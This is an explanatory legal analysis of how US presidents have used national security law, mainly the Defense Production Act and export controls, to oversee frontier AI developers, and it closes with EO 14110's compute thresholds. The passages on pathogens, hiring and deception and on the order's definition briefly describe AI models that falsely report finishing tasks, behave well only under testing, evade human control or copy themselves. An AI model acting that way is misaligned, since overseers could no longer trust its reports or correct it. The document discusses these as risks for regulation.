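# National security law as the basis for US oversight of frontier AI models

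## How a president can oversee AI companies without a new law

Congress has passed no general law for overseeing the most capable AI models. Since October 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump have instead dealt with the companies that build them through security authority, meaning legal powers for national defense, intelligence, export control or emergencies rather than for consumer protection, civil rights or product safety. Biden issued an order using the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets a president direct, fund and question industry for the national defense. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. In June 2026, his administration used export control law to tell one company, Anthropic, to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models.

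Congress may still pass a statute, though probably not soon. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described Congress as deadlocked at the end of September 2026 and Trump as opposed to federal legislation. Speaker Mike Johnson said advances in the technology had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete.

### Frontier models, and why officials want to see them early

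A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance of its time. The AI systems that armies and spy agencies adopted in the 2010s each did roughly one job, such as recognizing faces or voices. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts those systems with the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which perform well across a far wider range of tasks. Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models.

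The definition is relative, so a model drops out of the class once enough others surpass it, even if the model itself hasn't changed. A rule therefore needs a more exact criterion. The 2023 order used the amount of computing that went into training, while the 2026 order relies on a classified test of hacking ability.

Reviewing models before release matters because some abilities help both attackers and defenders, and timing decides who benefits first. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public use over safety concerns. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that models of that class can find security flaws with extraordinary speed, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos by May 2026. If a rural hospital or a local utility gets such a model a month before the public does, its staff can patch the flaws the model finds without having to race attackers who got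 it on the same day. Some releases are also irreversible, because nobody can collect the copies once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

Governments want to use the models as well as guard against them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, worried that the country could have the best models and still lose by not using them. But the Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that early government access carries a risk, because gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

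### What an executive order can do to a company

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to officials who work for him. The Constitution does not mention such orders, but presidents have issued them since George Washington. *Executive Orders*, a guide for Congress (Richards, 2021), explains that an order has legal force only if the president draws on a power in the Constitution or one that Congress has delegated to him, which is the most important rule for AI companies.

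A president can, on his own authority, tell the secretary of commerce to ask a company for a model, but he needs a statute to make the company agree. Richards gives the example of the Defense Production Act, which includes the phrase "The President is hereby authorized." In April 2020 Trump invoked the Act to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic, which suggests how broadly "national defense" can be interpreted.

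The leading case on the limits of this power, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, was about national security. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the nation's steel mills because steelworkers were about to strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power, even in wartime.

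Courts now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in that case, which sorts presidential acts by what Congress has done. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the act. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight," and the result depends heavily on events. His power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Jackson put Truman in this last category because Congress had provided other ways to seize property and Truman had not used them.

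The same analysis applies to frontier models as to the steel mills. A president who demands reports under the DPA can at least cite authority granted by Congress, although a company may argue that the grant does not cover its case. A president who announced that no model may go on sale without federal permission would have no statute to cite. He would be in the zone of twilight, and his position would be weaker still if Congress had already rejected such a rule.

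The Trump administration used both kinds of instrument within ten days. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He cited only the Constitution and the laws in general as his authority, without naming a statute. The review in the order is voluntary, and one clause bars reading that part of the order as authorizing mandatory licensing, which would forbid release without government permission.

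A developer can decline the June 2 review without breaking any law, but Anthropic was legally required to comply with the letter the Commerce Department sent it on June 12. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identified two grounds for the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is an export regulation under which Commerce can tell a particular person that specific exports require a license.

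Orders are also easy to undo, since a later president can generally revoke them. Congress can write an order into law, cancel it or refuse to fund it, but it seldom does. One study Richards cites suggests Congress has modified fewer than 4 percent of orders. A company that wants to fight an order in court usually challenges what an agency did under it, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies must act, does not let courts directly review the president's own actions.

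### How a national security memorandum differs

Executive orders and presidential directives hardly differ in law. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), a Justice Department opinion, holds that the substance of a president's decision controls, whatever the document is called. Both stay in force after a new president takes office, until a president changes them or they end by their own terms.

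The practical difference between executive orders and memoranda is mostly secrecy. The government must print executive orders in the Federal Register unless they concern only federal agencies and staff or lack general legal effect. It must print a memorandum only if the president decides that it has general legal effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) says that many national security directives are classified and may stay so for decades. Presidents also keep renaming these directives, so Biden's National Security Memorandum (NSM) and Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum are the same type of document. The NSM on AI, dated October 24, 2024, is nearly 40 pages long, and a White House official had said beforehand that part of it would remain classified.

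Presidents have used national security directives for domestic purposes. *Overlooked Orders* (Galvin, 2024) reviews the available directives since Jimmy Carter's presidency. In 1986 Ronald Reagan told the Departments of Defense and Commerce to give American makers of machine tools an incentive to improve production. In 2022 Joe Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to investigate fishing vessels suspected of using forced labor. Galvin argues that a president has a stronger legal basis for commanding agencies when he invokes national security than when he issues an ordinary directive. The strictest theory she considers lets a president direct the execution of a statute only if the statute names him, but even that theory allows some national security directives.

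Her argument concerns the president and his agencies, though, and does not establish any power over private developers. The 2024 NSM's wording reflects the same limit. Biden told officials to "coordinate" permits and incentives for power plants and data centers. CSIS reads the verb as a tacit admission that Congress and state and local governments hold much of the authority over budgets and regulation.

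### Information, testing, restriction, penalty

A government that wants some control over a developer can do four things, and they need different amounts of legal power.

The government can require an AI company to report what it is training, how it protects the model and what its own safety tests found. Officials learn only what the company reports. Biden's 2023 executive order did this under section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the government obtain information from companies.

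The government can test a model by having officials or outside experts run it. So far this has depended on the companies' consent. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 Commerce announced further testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under a framework in the June 2026 order, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The companies' consent may not be entirely free, since Axios reported that they saw cooperation as a way to avoid "more draconian steps."

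Restricting release is a stronger measure because the government decides who may have the model. Licensing is the fullest form of this, but a narrower rule can have much the same effect. The export rule in the June 12 letter covered foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States," but Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The shutdown lasted about two weeks.

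Finally, the government can penalize the company. In about March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk," which effectively blacklisted it. A restriction also costs a company money, but it applies to a particular model, whereas the Pentagon's label applied to Anthropic as a supplier.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," promising internal controls and independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding," but Duball noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

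### The agencies

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs export licensing and can compel companies to comply. The department also has an AI institute, within NIST, that tests models and writes guidance but depends on companies' cooperation. The institute began as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Biden's national security memorandum (NSM) had made it the "primary point of contact" for companies on testing.

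The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Defense Department's electronic intelligence and code-making agency. Under the 2026 order, its director decides which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those that a classified test finds to have advanced cyber capabilities. The Defense Department, which Trump also calls the Department of War, is a large AI customer, and its power over developers comes largely from what it buys or refuses to buy.

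The same order puts Treasury in charge of forming a clearinghouse through which government and industry find and fix software flaws. The Congressional Research Service noted that Treasury had not specifically requested money for this in its 2027 budget. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories and maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile. Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026 directs it, alongside defense and intelligence officials, to help companies secure data centers and advanced AI. Homeland Security takes part through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

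The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, has no task in the 2026 order. That September, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the bodies that would deal with misuse of frontier models.

### Chronology

- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which includes reporting duties for developers under the DPA.
- October 24, 2024: Biden issues the NSM on AI, with a companion framework for agencies' own use of the technology.
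- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 2025: Commerce renames AISI as CAISI.
- November 24, 2025: Trump launches the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program for AI in science.
- December 11, 2025: Trump signs an order against state AI laws, listed with the Genesis order on the administration's site, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*.
- About March 2026: The Pentagon declares Anthropic a supply chain risk.
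- May 2026: Commerce announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary review of frontier models.
- June 5, 2026: Trump issues National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on AI for national security agencies.
- June 12, 2026: Commerce orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
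- June 24, 2026: The White House is pressing Meta to join other developers in submitting models for review, as Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.
- June 30, 2026: The administration lifts the controls on Anthropic, which restores global access to Fable 5 by the next day, according to Fortune (2026).
- August 1, 2026: The administration meets its deadline for the voluntary testing framework but keeps the contents secret, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.
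- September 10, 2026: The framework is still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
- September 29, 2026: Trump makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, and technology companies sign a separate accord, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.
- November 28, 2026: Deadline for Trump's science adviser to draft a legal definition, counting the 60 days that Stanciuc (2026) gives in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

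## National defense: what the Defense Production Act lets the government ask

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War, so that President Truman could get American factories to make what the armed forces needed. In October 2023, President Biden used this supply law to require AI developers to report on their models, security and safety tests. Whether he had the power to do that depends mostly on how broadly the Act's phrases "national defense" and "necessary or appropriate" can be read.

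### What is left of the 1950 law

*The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) traces the law to the War Powers Acts of the Second World War. The 1950 version let the president requisition property, ration consumer goods, fix wages and prices, control credit and force settlements in some labor disputes. Truman still had the requisition power when he seized the steel mills in 1952, and his failure to use it counted against him. Congress let four of the Act's seven titles lapse in 1953, including the one that granted the requisition power.

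Because the original bill dealt with prices and credit, the House and Senate sent it to their banking committees, whose successors still oversee the Act. A dispute in Congress over what AI developers must report under the DPA would therefore start in committees that mostly handle banks and housing.

Titles I, III and VII of the Act remain. Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones. Title III lets him pay companies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and various other provisions, including section 705 on gathering information, a procedure that lets competitors cooperate without breaking antitrust law, and the government's review of foreign takeovers.

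Title I gives the president the act's strongest power. He can require a company to accept an order that he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense, and to fill it before anyone else's. Commerce Department rules rate each of these orders "DO" or "DX". A company must fill DO orders before unrated ones, and DX orders before all others. Most uses are routine, since the Defense Department rates virtually all its eligible contracts. Civilian agencies use Title I in emergencies. Congress's auditors counted at least 73 uses against COVID-19 between March 2020 and September 2021, according to Neenan and Nicastro, and in 2001 officials used it to get natural gas to utilities facing blackouts.

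A rated order could require an AI developer to run models for the Pentagon before serving its commercial customers. The Trump administration threatened to use Title I against Anthropic in 2026.

Title I also contains the Act's closest equivalent to a power to keep a model off the market. The president can "allocate" materials, services and facilities, which in the Second World War meant deciding who got scarce metal. Presidents did not use this power for decades after the Cold War, until federal officials allocated medical supplies during the pandemic. To use it, the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting the civilian market, a condition quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The computing capacity that runs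 a frontier model may well be scarce, but the model itself is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

Under Title III, the government lends money, guarantees loans, or promises to buy what a company will make. In September 2023, the Defense Department used it for a $90 million agreement with Albemarle to expand lithium mining. In July 2025, the department used Title III to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earth elements, although the Act does not explicitly authorize buying shares. The government routinely interprets the DPA broadly, and began doing so well before anyone applied it to AI.

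### How Congress widened "national defense"

In 1950 national defense meant the work of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and any other agency "directly or indirectly and substantially concerned with the national defense." Congress has since replaced that with a list of programs. It now covers:

- military and energy production or construction
- military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations
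- homeland security, stockpiling and space
- emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law
- protecting and restoring critical infrastructure
- "any directly related activity," a phrase attached to the military, energy, homeland security and similar programs.

Congress added emergency preparedness to the Act's definition of "national defense" in 1994, critical infrastructure protection in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. These additions let the government use a Korean War statute for hurricane protection in Louisiana in 2013 and disaster relief in Puerto Rico in 2017.

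Two entries on the list, homeland security and emergency preparedness, matter especially for AI. The Act defines homeland security as efforts to prevent terrorist attacks, reduce the country's vulnerability to them, limit the damage and recover. Emergency preparedness is broader. It covers measures to prepare for a hazard or reduce its effects on civilians, and under the Stafford Act a hazard can be a natural disaster, an accident or a deliberate act.

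Critics say the term "national defense" no longer has limits. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the law "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" and blames administrations of both parties. Nine days after the essay appeared, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the latest funding under the law was for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

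But the list includes energy production, so its wording can cover a gas pipeline. Grabow's complaint is stronger against the discretion that Congress left the president, who largely decides for himself when the country needs something badly enough. Members of Congress tend to raise this issue when they dislike the result. Some opposed Biden's use of Title III for clean energy, and others had pressed Trump to use the Act faster during the pandemic.

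The list still omits consumer protection, fair treatment at work, privacy and elections. To use the DPA on one of those subjects, an official has to connect the subject to a program on the list.

### Section 705

Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." He can require reports and records, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony, according to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. A 2012 executive order delegated this power to the secretary of commerce.

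The President may request only information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," for enforcing or administering the Act. Congress also required regulations that limit this power. Before an inquiry begins, someone with authority must define its scope and purpose, and officials must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data.

In practice, the government has mostly used the section to conduct surveys. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export licensing, sends them to companies in a chosen industry and uses the answers in its industrial base assessments. The bureau says their purpose is to monitor trends, compare companies' performance and draw attention to "diminishing manufacturing capabilities." The surveys help the government decide, for example, whether to spend Title III money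 on a casting plant that is about to lose its last skilled workers.

A company that ignores a demand risks a fine of up to $10,000, and its officers can face up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, so criminal liability and the prospect of a court enforcing a subpoena are more likely to make it comply.

The section also protects companies. Information they give in confidence generally stays confidential, though the president may release it if he determines that withholding it would harm national defense. An official who willfully discloses confidential information faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, according to FindLaw's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. Anyone who receives a subpoena may bring a lawyer and record the testimony.

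Section 705 gives the government a more modest power than Title I does. A company only has to answer the survey. It does not have to accept an order, change its product or hold back a sale. This limited demand was the strongest legal point in favor of the 2023 duty.

### The case for the 2023 duty

Biden's use of section 705 required that AI developers belong to the industrial base the Act covers, that knowing what their models can do serve national defense, and that the request help the government administer the Act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, objected to this use of the Act, as did the National Taxpayers Union, industry groups and some members of Congress. No court ruled on it before Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

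The easiest point to establish is that frontier AI developers belong to the industrial base. Congress defined the base as domestic sources that supply materials or services for defense, or that "would be reasonably expected" to do so. Services are enough, so it doesn't matter that a model is not a manufactured good. The leading developers were selling chatbots to consumers and offices, but armies and spy agencies were already using narrower AI systems, so it was reasonable in 2023 to expect them to want general-purpose ones. A skeptic can fairly worry that the definition is too broad, since almost any software company might someday sell to the Pentagon, but that is a weak objection in the case of frontier models.

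The definition requires a domestic source to do its work in the United States or Canada, so a Chinese developer is not part of the industrial base, however good its models are. An assessment of the American industry could therefore cover only some of the dangers Americans faced from AI.

It is harder to show that safety information serves the kind of defense the DPA covers. The Act's declaration of policy, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (War and National Defense), says that defense agencies should "continuously assess the capability of the domestic industrial base" to meet production needs, including the supply of materials and skilled labor. On a natural reading, capability here means the ability to produce enough. For an explosives maker, assessing it would mean asking how much the company can ship by spring. Biden's order was closer to asking whether the explosives might go off in the warehouse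 or be used by a thief.

The best reply starts from the same declaration, in which Congress also said that officials should use the Act's powers to reduce the country's vulnerability to terrorist attacks and listed the protection of critical infrastructure among the needs the Act serves. An official who asks whether a model could help someone attack a power grid is pursuing those aims directly. Some safety information is also supply information. The Pentagon can't rely on a model that a foreign government has stolen, or that fails whenever a user phrases a request cleverly, so security measures and test results bear on whether industry can deliver a model the military can use.

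That reply covers much of what the government asked for, but not everything a safety regulator would want. It works for theft, hacking and weapons, but is weaker for risks further removed from the programs on the list.

The objection is strongest on the requirement that information serve the "administration" of the Act. Congress gave the president large powers over production, and Section 705 lets him collect the facts he needs to use them. In 2023 Biden was not putting government AI orders ahead of private ones or using Title III to pay for frontier models, so critics can ask what program the information was meant to help administer. They can add that the 2023 order required ongoing reports, which looks more like supervision than a survey.

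Defenders can cite the words "in his discretion" and the usual order of events. A president cannot know whether to use Title I or Title III on an industry until he understands it, which is the reason Neenan and Nicastro give for the information power. The bureau's surveys often come before any decision to spend money, and many never lead to one. On this view, assessing the industrial base is itself part of administering the Act, since Congress said agencies should do it continuously.

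This argument is convincing for a survey of who is training large models, with how much computing and under what security. It is less convincing for an ongoing duty whose main purpose is to tell the government whether a product is safe. If assessment alone always counts as administration, section 705 has almost no limit, because any industry could someday matter to national defense. A court worried about this could uphold the questions about computing and security but reject some of those about model behavior.

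Critics have a weaker argument under the rule against collecting data that the government already has. In July 2023, several developers promised the White House that they would share safety information, and they published some of it. But a company's own selective account is not authoritative data from a responsible agency, and no agency had such data in 2023.

### Major questions and compelled speech

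Opponents can also challenge the duty under the major questions doctrine, which doesn't require parsing section 705. Courts applying the doctrine expect clear authorization from Congress before they let the executive branch use an old or general statute to settle a matter of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject an Obama-era plan that would have moved electricity generation away from coal.

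AI looks like such a matter. Congress had held hearings and debated bills without passing a general AI law, and it is unlikely to have put one in the information clause of a 1950 supply act. But courts have mostly used the doctrine to strike down measures that changed what people could do or what they had to pay. A developer that filed its reports could release any model it liked. Reporting took some staff time and meant handing over secrets, which was uncomfortable, but Congress had plainly authorized the president to collect information from companies.

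The national security setting may also help the government, although the justices disagree about how much. In 2025 Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held that a 1977 emergency powers law did not let the president impose tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. Tariffs are taxes, and the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, so the ruling doesn't apply directly to a reporting duty. But it suggests that a president cannot count on avoiding the doctrine by invoking an emergency or national defense.

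The major questions objection is weak if officials only file the reports and use them for planning. But if they respond to a worrying report by calling the company to suggest that it delay the model's release, a judge might see the beginnings of a licensing system that Congress never approved.

The compelled speech objection comes from the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts generally let the government require plain facts from businesses, since tax collection and pollution monitoring depend on them. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an agency's demand for reports, holding that such a demand is valid if the agency has authority to make it, it is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. The information a company provides under Section 705 also usually stays confidential,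 so the company isn't delivering the government's message to its customers.

A reporting requirement is more open to a free-speech challenge when it asks for opinions instead of facts. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because the state was forcing them to take positions on contested subjects. The amount of computing used in a training run is a fact, and so is the result of a test of whether a model can help with nerve agents, though someone had to choose the test. A demand that a company explain whether its model is biased or manipulative would be closer to the California case. So on speech grounds, too, the safest questions are those about computing, security and weapons.

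### Pathogens, hiring and deception

Three examples show how much the definition of national defense leaves in and out.

The first case is a model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. A section 705 request about this model would have a strong legal basis. If the worry is a terrorist, the threat fits the Act's definition of homeland security almost word for word. If the worry is a laboratory accident, emergency preparedness probably covers it, because a hazard can be accidental. The information also relates to something the government does under the Act. It used DPA powers to secure vaccines and medical supplies during COVID-19 and would do so again in an outbreak, and knowing which pathogens a model makes easier to produce could help it decide what to stockpile.

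Nothing on the DPA's list covers a model that screens job applicants and rejects qualified women, although the harm is real and federal civil rights law already prohibits it. The best argument for using the DPA would rely on labor supply. Congress wants agencies to assess whether defense industries have enough skilled workers, so if shipyards relied on a model that turned away good welders, officials could ask how many welders the yards were losing. Unfairness to women would matter only to the extent that it affected that number. Officials would have no basis under the DPA to ask about the same model at a restaurant chain.

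Whether a model that deceives its operators falls within the definition of national defense depends on where it is used. Such a model might report that it finished a task it had skipped, or behave well only when it detects a test. A model that lies to technicians at a power company threatens critical infrastructure, and one that lies to military planners makes the armed forces' supplier unreliable, so both fall within the definition. A model that lies to a retailer about inventory is a bad product, but it falls outside the definition because it does not affect national defense.

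A defender of the duty would say that this distinction is artificial for a general-purpose model, because the retailer and the power company may be using the same one, and it is worth knowing whether a model tends to deceive before anyone decides where to install it. That is a good argument for asking about deception in any frontier model the government or a utility might buy, which in practice means most of them. But the official still has to justify the question by pointing to a possible customer, which is unnecessary in the pathogen case because the danger itself is on the list.

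Loss of control, the risk that a model evades its developers' correction, would at its worst be a national emergency. But its early signs in a laboratory look like a research problem, so an official has to argue that odd behavior now could lead to disaster later. The DPA permits that argument, but a lawyer who wants an easy approval will write the request about pathogens and hacking instead.

### The Act's expiry date

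Most of the DPA has always been temporary. Congress had reauthorized the Act at least 53 times by August 2026, sometimes for only a few months. A 2018 law extended it until September 30, 2025. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then revived it until September 30, 2026.

Congress has almost certainly moved that date to December 11, 2026. Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from August 2, makes the change. The version the House took up on September 1, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), has the neighboring extensions under the same section numbers. According to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the Senate passed the bill 90–6 on August 8, the House cleared it 370–48, and it became law the day after the House vote.

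The extension is part of a stopgap law that also funds the government until December 11. Extending the funding would not by itself extend the DPA, because section 2004 sets a separate expiration date in the Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a December proposal, would move the funding deadline to March 19, 2027.

Section 705 is among the parts of the Act that expire. The expiry clause exempts only a few sections, including those on foreign takeovers, voluntary agreements between companies, and liability for following the government's orders. But section 705 has its own timing rule, which lets the president use it while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter." The government could argue that this specific rule prevails and that its power to ask survives a lapse, while a company could argue that Congress ended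 the whole section on the expiry date.

Even if the government won that dispute, it would gain little, because a request still has to help administer the Act, and little of the Act is left to administer after a lapse. Officials could probably use the extra time to check how companies had carried out old orders and loans, but a new reporting duty for AI developers would be hard to justify on that basis.

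Past lapses have done less damage than one might expect. When the DPA expired in October 1990, Congress took ten months to renew it and then backdated the renewal to cover the gap. A developer that refused to report during a lapse would risk Congress doing the same again.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

The House Financial Services Committee approved a longer-term replacement, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), by 41 votes to 0 on April 15, 2026. The bill would extend the Defense Production Act to September 30, 2031. No senator had introduced a companion bill by mid-August, when the Congressional Research Service published its analysis.

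The most important restriction for AI companies is on Title I. At present, a president can make companies put government orders first if he considers the orders necessary or appropriate for national defense. Under the restriction, he could do so only in a national emergency that he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This would make it harder to threaten one company with Title I during a contract dispute, but not impossible, since a president can declare a national emergency on his own.

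The bill places no such condition on section 705. It would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still small for a frontier developer, and raise the fine for leaking that information by the same amount.

It would also bar the president from using information gathered under the Act to obtain sensitive personal data, meaning data whose loss or disclosure could cause substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. AI developers hold a lot of such data in users' conversations about their health, money and marriages. If the bar became law, officials could still ask how often users tried to build weapons with a model, but they would have trouble getting the conversations themselves.

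The definition of national defense would expand again, this time to include preparing for and responding to public health emergencies. That would settle most remaining doubts about whether it covers the pathogen case, including a natural outbreak in which a model had given people dangerous advice, but it would not extend the definition to the hiring case.

One provision of the bill names AI. It would create a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology within the interagency committee that reports on how agencies use the DPA. The subcommittee would consider AI, biotechnology, semiconductors and several other fields, choose which technologies to study, and analyze their effects on activities essential to national defense.

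That provision does not require developers to report anything, but it could strengthen a future section 705 request, because the weakest part of the 2023 argument was the link to administering the Act. If Congress gave a DPA body the task of studying AI's effects on defense, officials could cite that statutory duty as their reason for collecting information. The study would still have to concern national defense, so a president would have no more basis for asking about unfair hiring than Biden had in 2023.

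## Dual-use foundation model: who had to report, and what

President Biden's October 2023 order used section 705 of the DPA to question companies about what it called "dual-use foundation models." *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines these models mainly by what they can do, such as help someone build a weapon. In practice, though, the amount of computing a company used determined whether it had to report. The reporting requirement therefore missed some dangerous models and could cover some harmless ones.

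### The definition

The term "dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. A developer trains a foundation model once on a large body of data, and people then adapt it to many tasks.

Under the order, the developer must have trained the model on "broad data," such as a large part of the public internet. The model must also generally use self-supervision, which means it learns by predicting missing pieces of its training material instead of studying examples that people have labeled, such as X-rays marked by radiologists. Chatbots learn mostly through self-supervision, by guessing the next word.

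The next condition is "at least tens of billions of parameters." Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The order gives no exact figure, so lawyers could dispute whether a model with 15 billion qualifies. A model with 8 billion does not qualify, even if it is very good at writing malware. The model must also be useful in a wide range of contexts, which excludes a program that only plays chess.

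The last condition is that the model performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or that someone could easily modify it to do so. The order does not define "easily". The modification clause matters most when a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone who has them can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on their own material, which can remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. For a similar reason, a model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to keep users from accessing the dangerous abilities.

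It gives three examples of dangerous tasks, introduced by "such as," so other tasks can qualify too.

The first example is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The baseline is what an amateur could manage without the model, so a model that repeats a textbook hardly lowers the barrier. A model that can work out why an amateur's culture keeps dying might lower it a lot. A model that helps only trained virologists doesn't fit this example, although it could still meet the general condition about public health.

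The cyberattack example covers models that enable powerful attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many possible targets. The ability to write convincing scam emails is not enough. A model that finds flaws only when an expert guides each step is harder to classify, because the example requires automation.

The final example is a model "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation." The order does not specify who does the evading. The phrase most naturally describes a model that deceives the people responsible for it, which is a form of loss of control. But "permitting" could also cover a model that helps a bank trader hide losses from his supervisors. On either reading, the deception must create a serious risk of the kind the definition lists.

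### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential" dual-use foundation models. The word "potential" was necessary because a model's capabilities can't be tested before it is trained. Without that word, a company could have waited to report until it knew what the trained model could do.

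Developers had to report on three subjects:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated physical and computer attacks
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers and look for flaws, along with what the company had done to make the model safer.

The order called for test results based on guidance that NIST, Commerce's standards institute, was to write. Until NIST finished it, companies had to include their results on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

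This part of the duty covered only tests that a company had conducted, so a developer that had never checked whether its model could help someone grow anthrax had no result to report. The interim list did not match the definition: it added self-replication but left out deception and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, although Commerce could still ask about those.

Separately, any individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report the cluster's location and computing power. This included companies that only rented their chips to others.

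### The compute thresholds

The order told the secretary of commerce to decide which models and clusters were large enough to report, after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence. Interim thresholds applied until the secretary decided.

| What the company had | Interim threshold for reporting |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
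| A model trained primarily on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | Machines in one data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second |

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. For most language models, a simple rule gives the approximate total:

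compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

Suppose a company plans a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens:

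6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26

The company has to report because its model is 2 percent over the threshold. If it stopped training at 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25 operations and the model would fall below the threshold, though users would be unlikely to notice any difference. The total also depends on how operations are counted. Chips often multiply and add in a single step, and an engineer who counted each such step as one operation would get 5.1 × 10^25 for the full training run. Commerce's 2024 proposal therefore specified that the step counts as two.

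Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, fell well below the threshold. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used in AI, lists the same figure. It puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6 × 10^25. The Claude figure is inferred from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, but an error of that size would still leave the model below the threshold.

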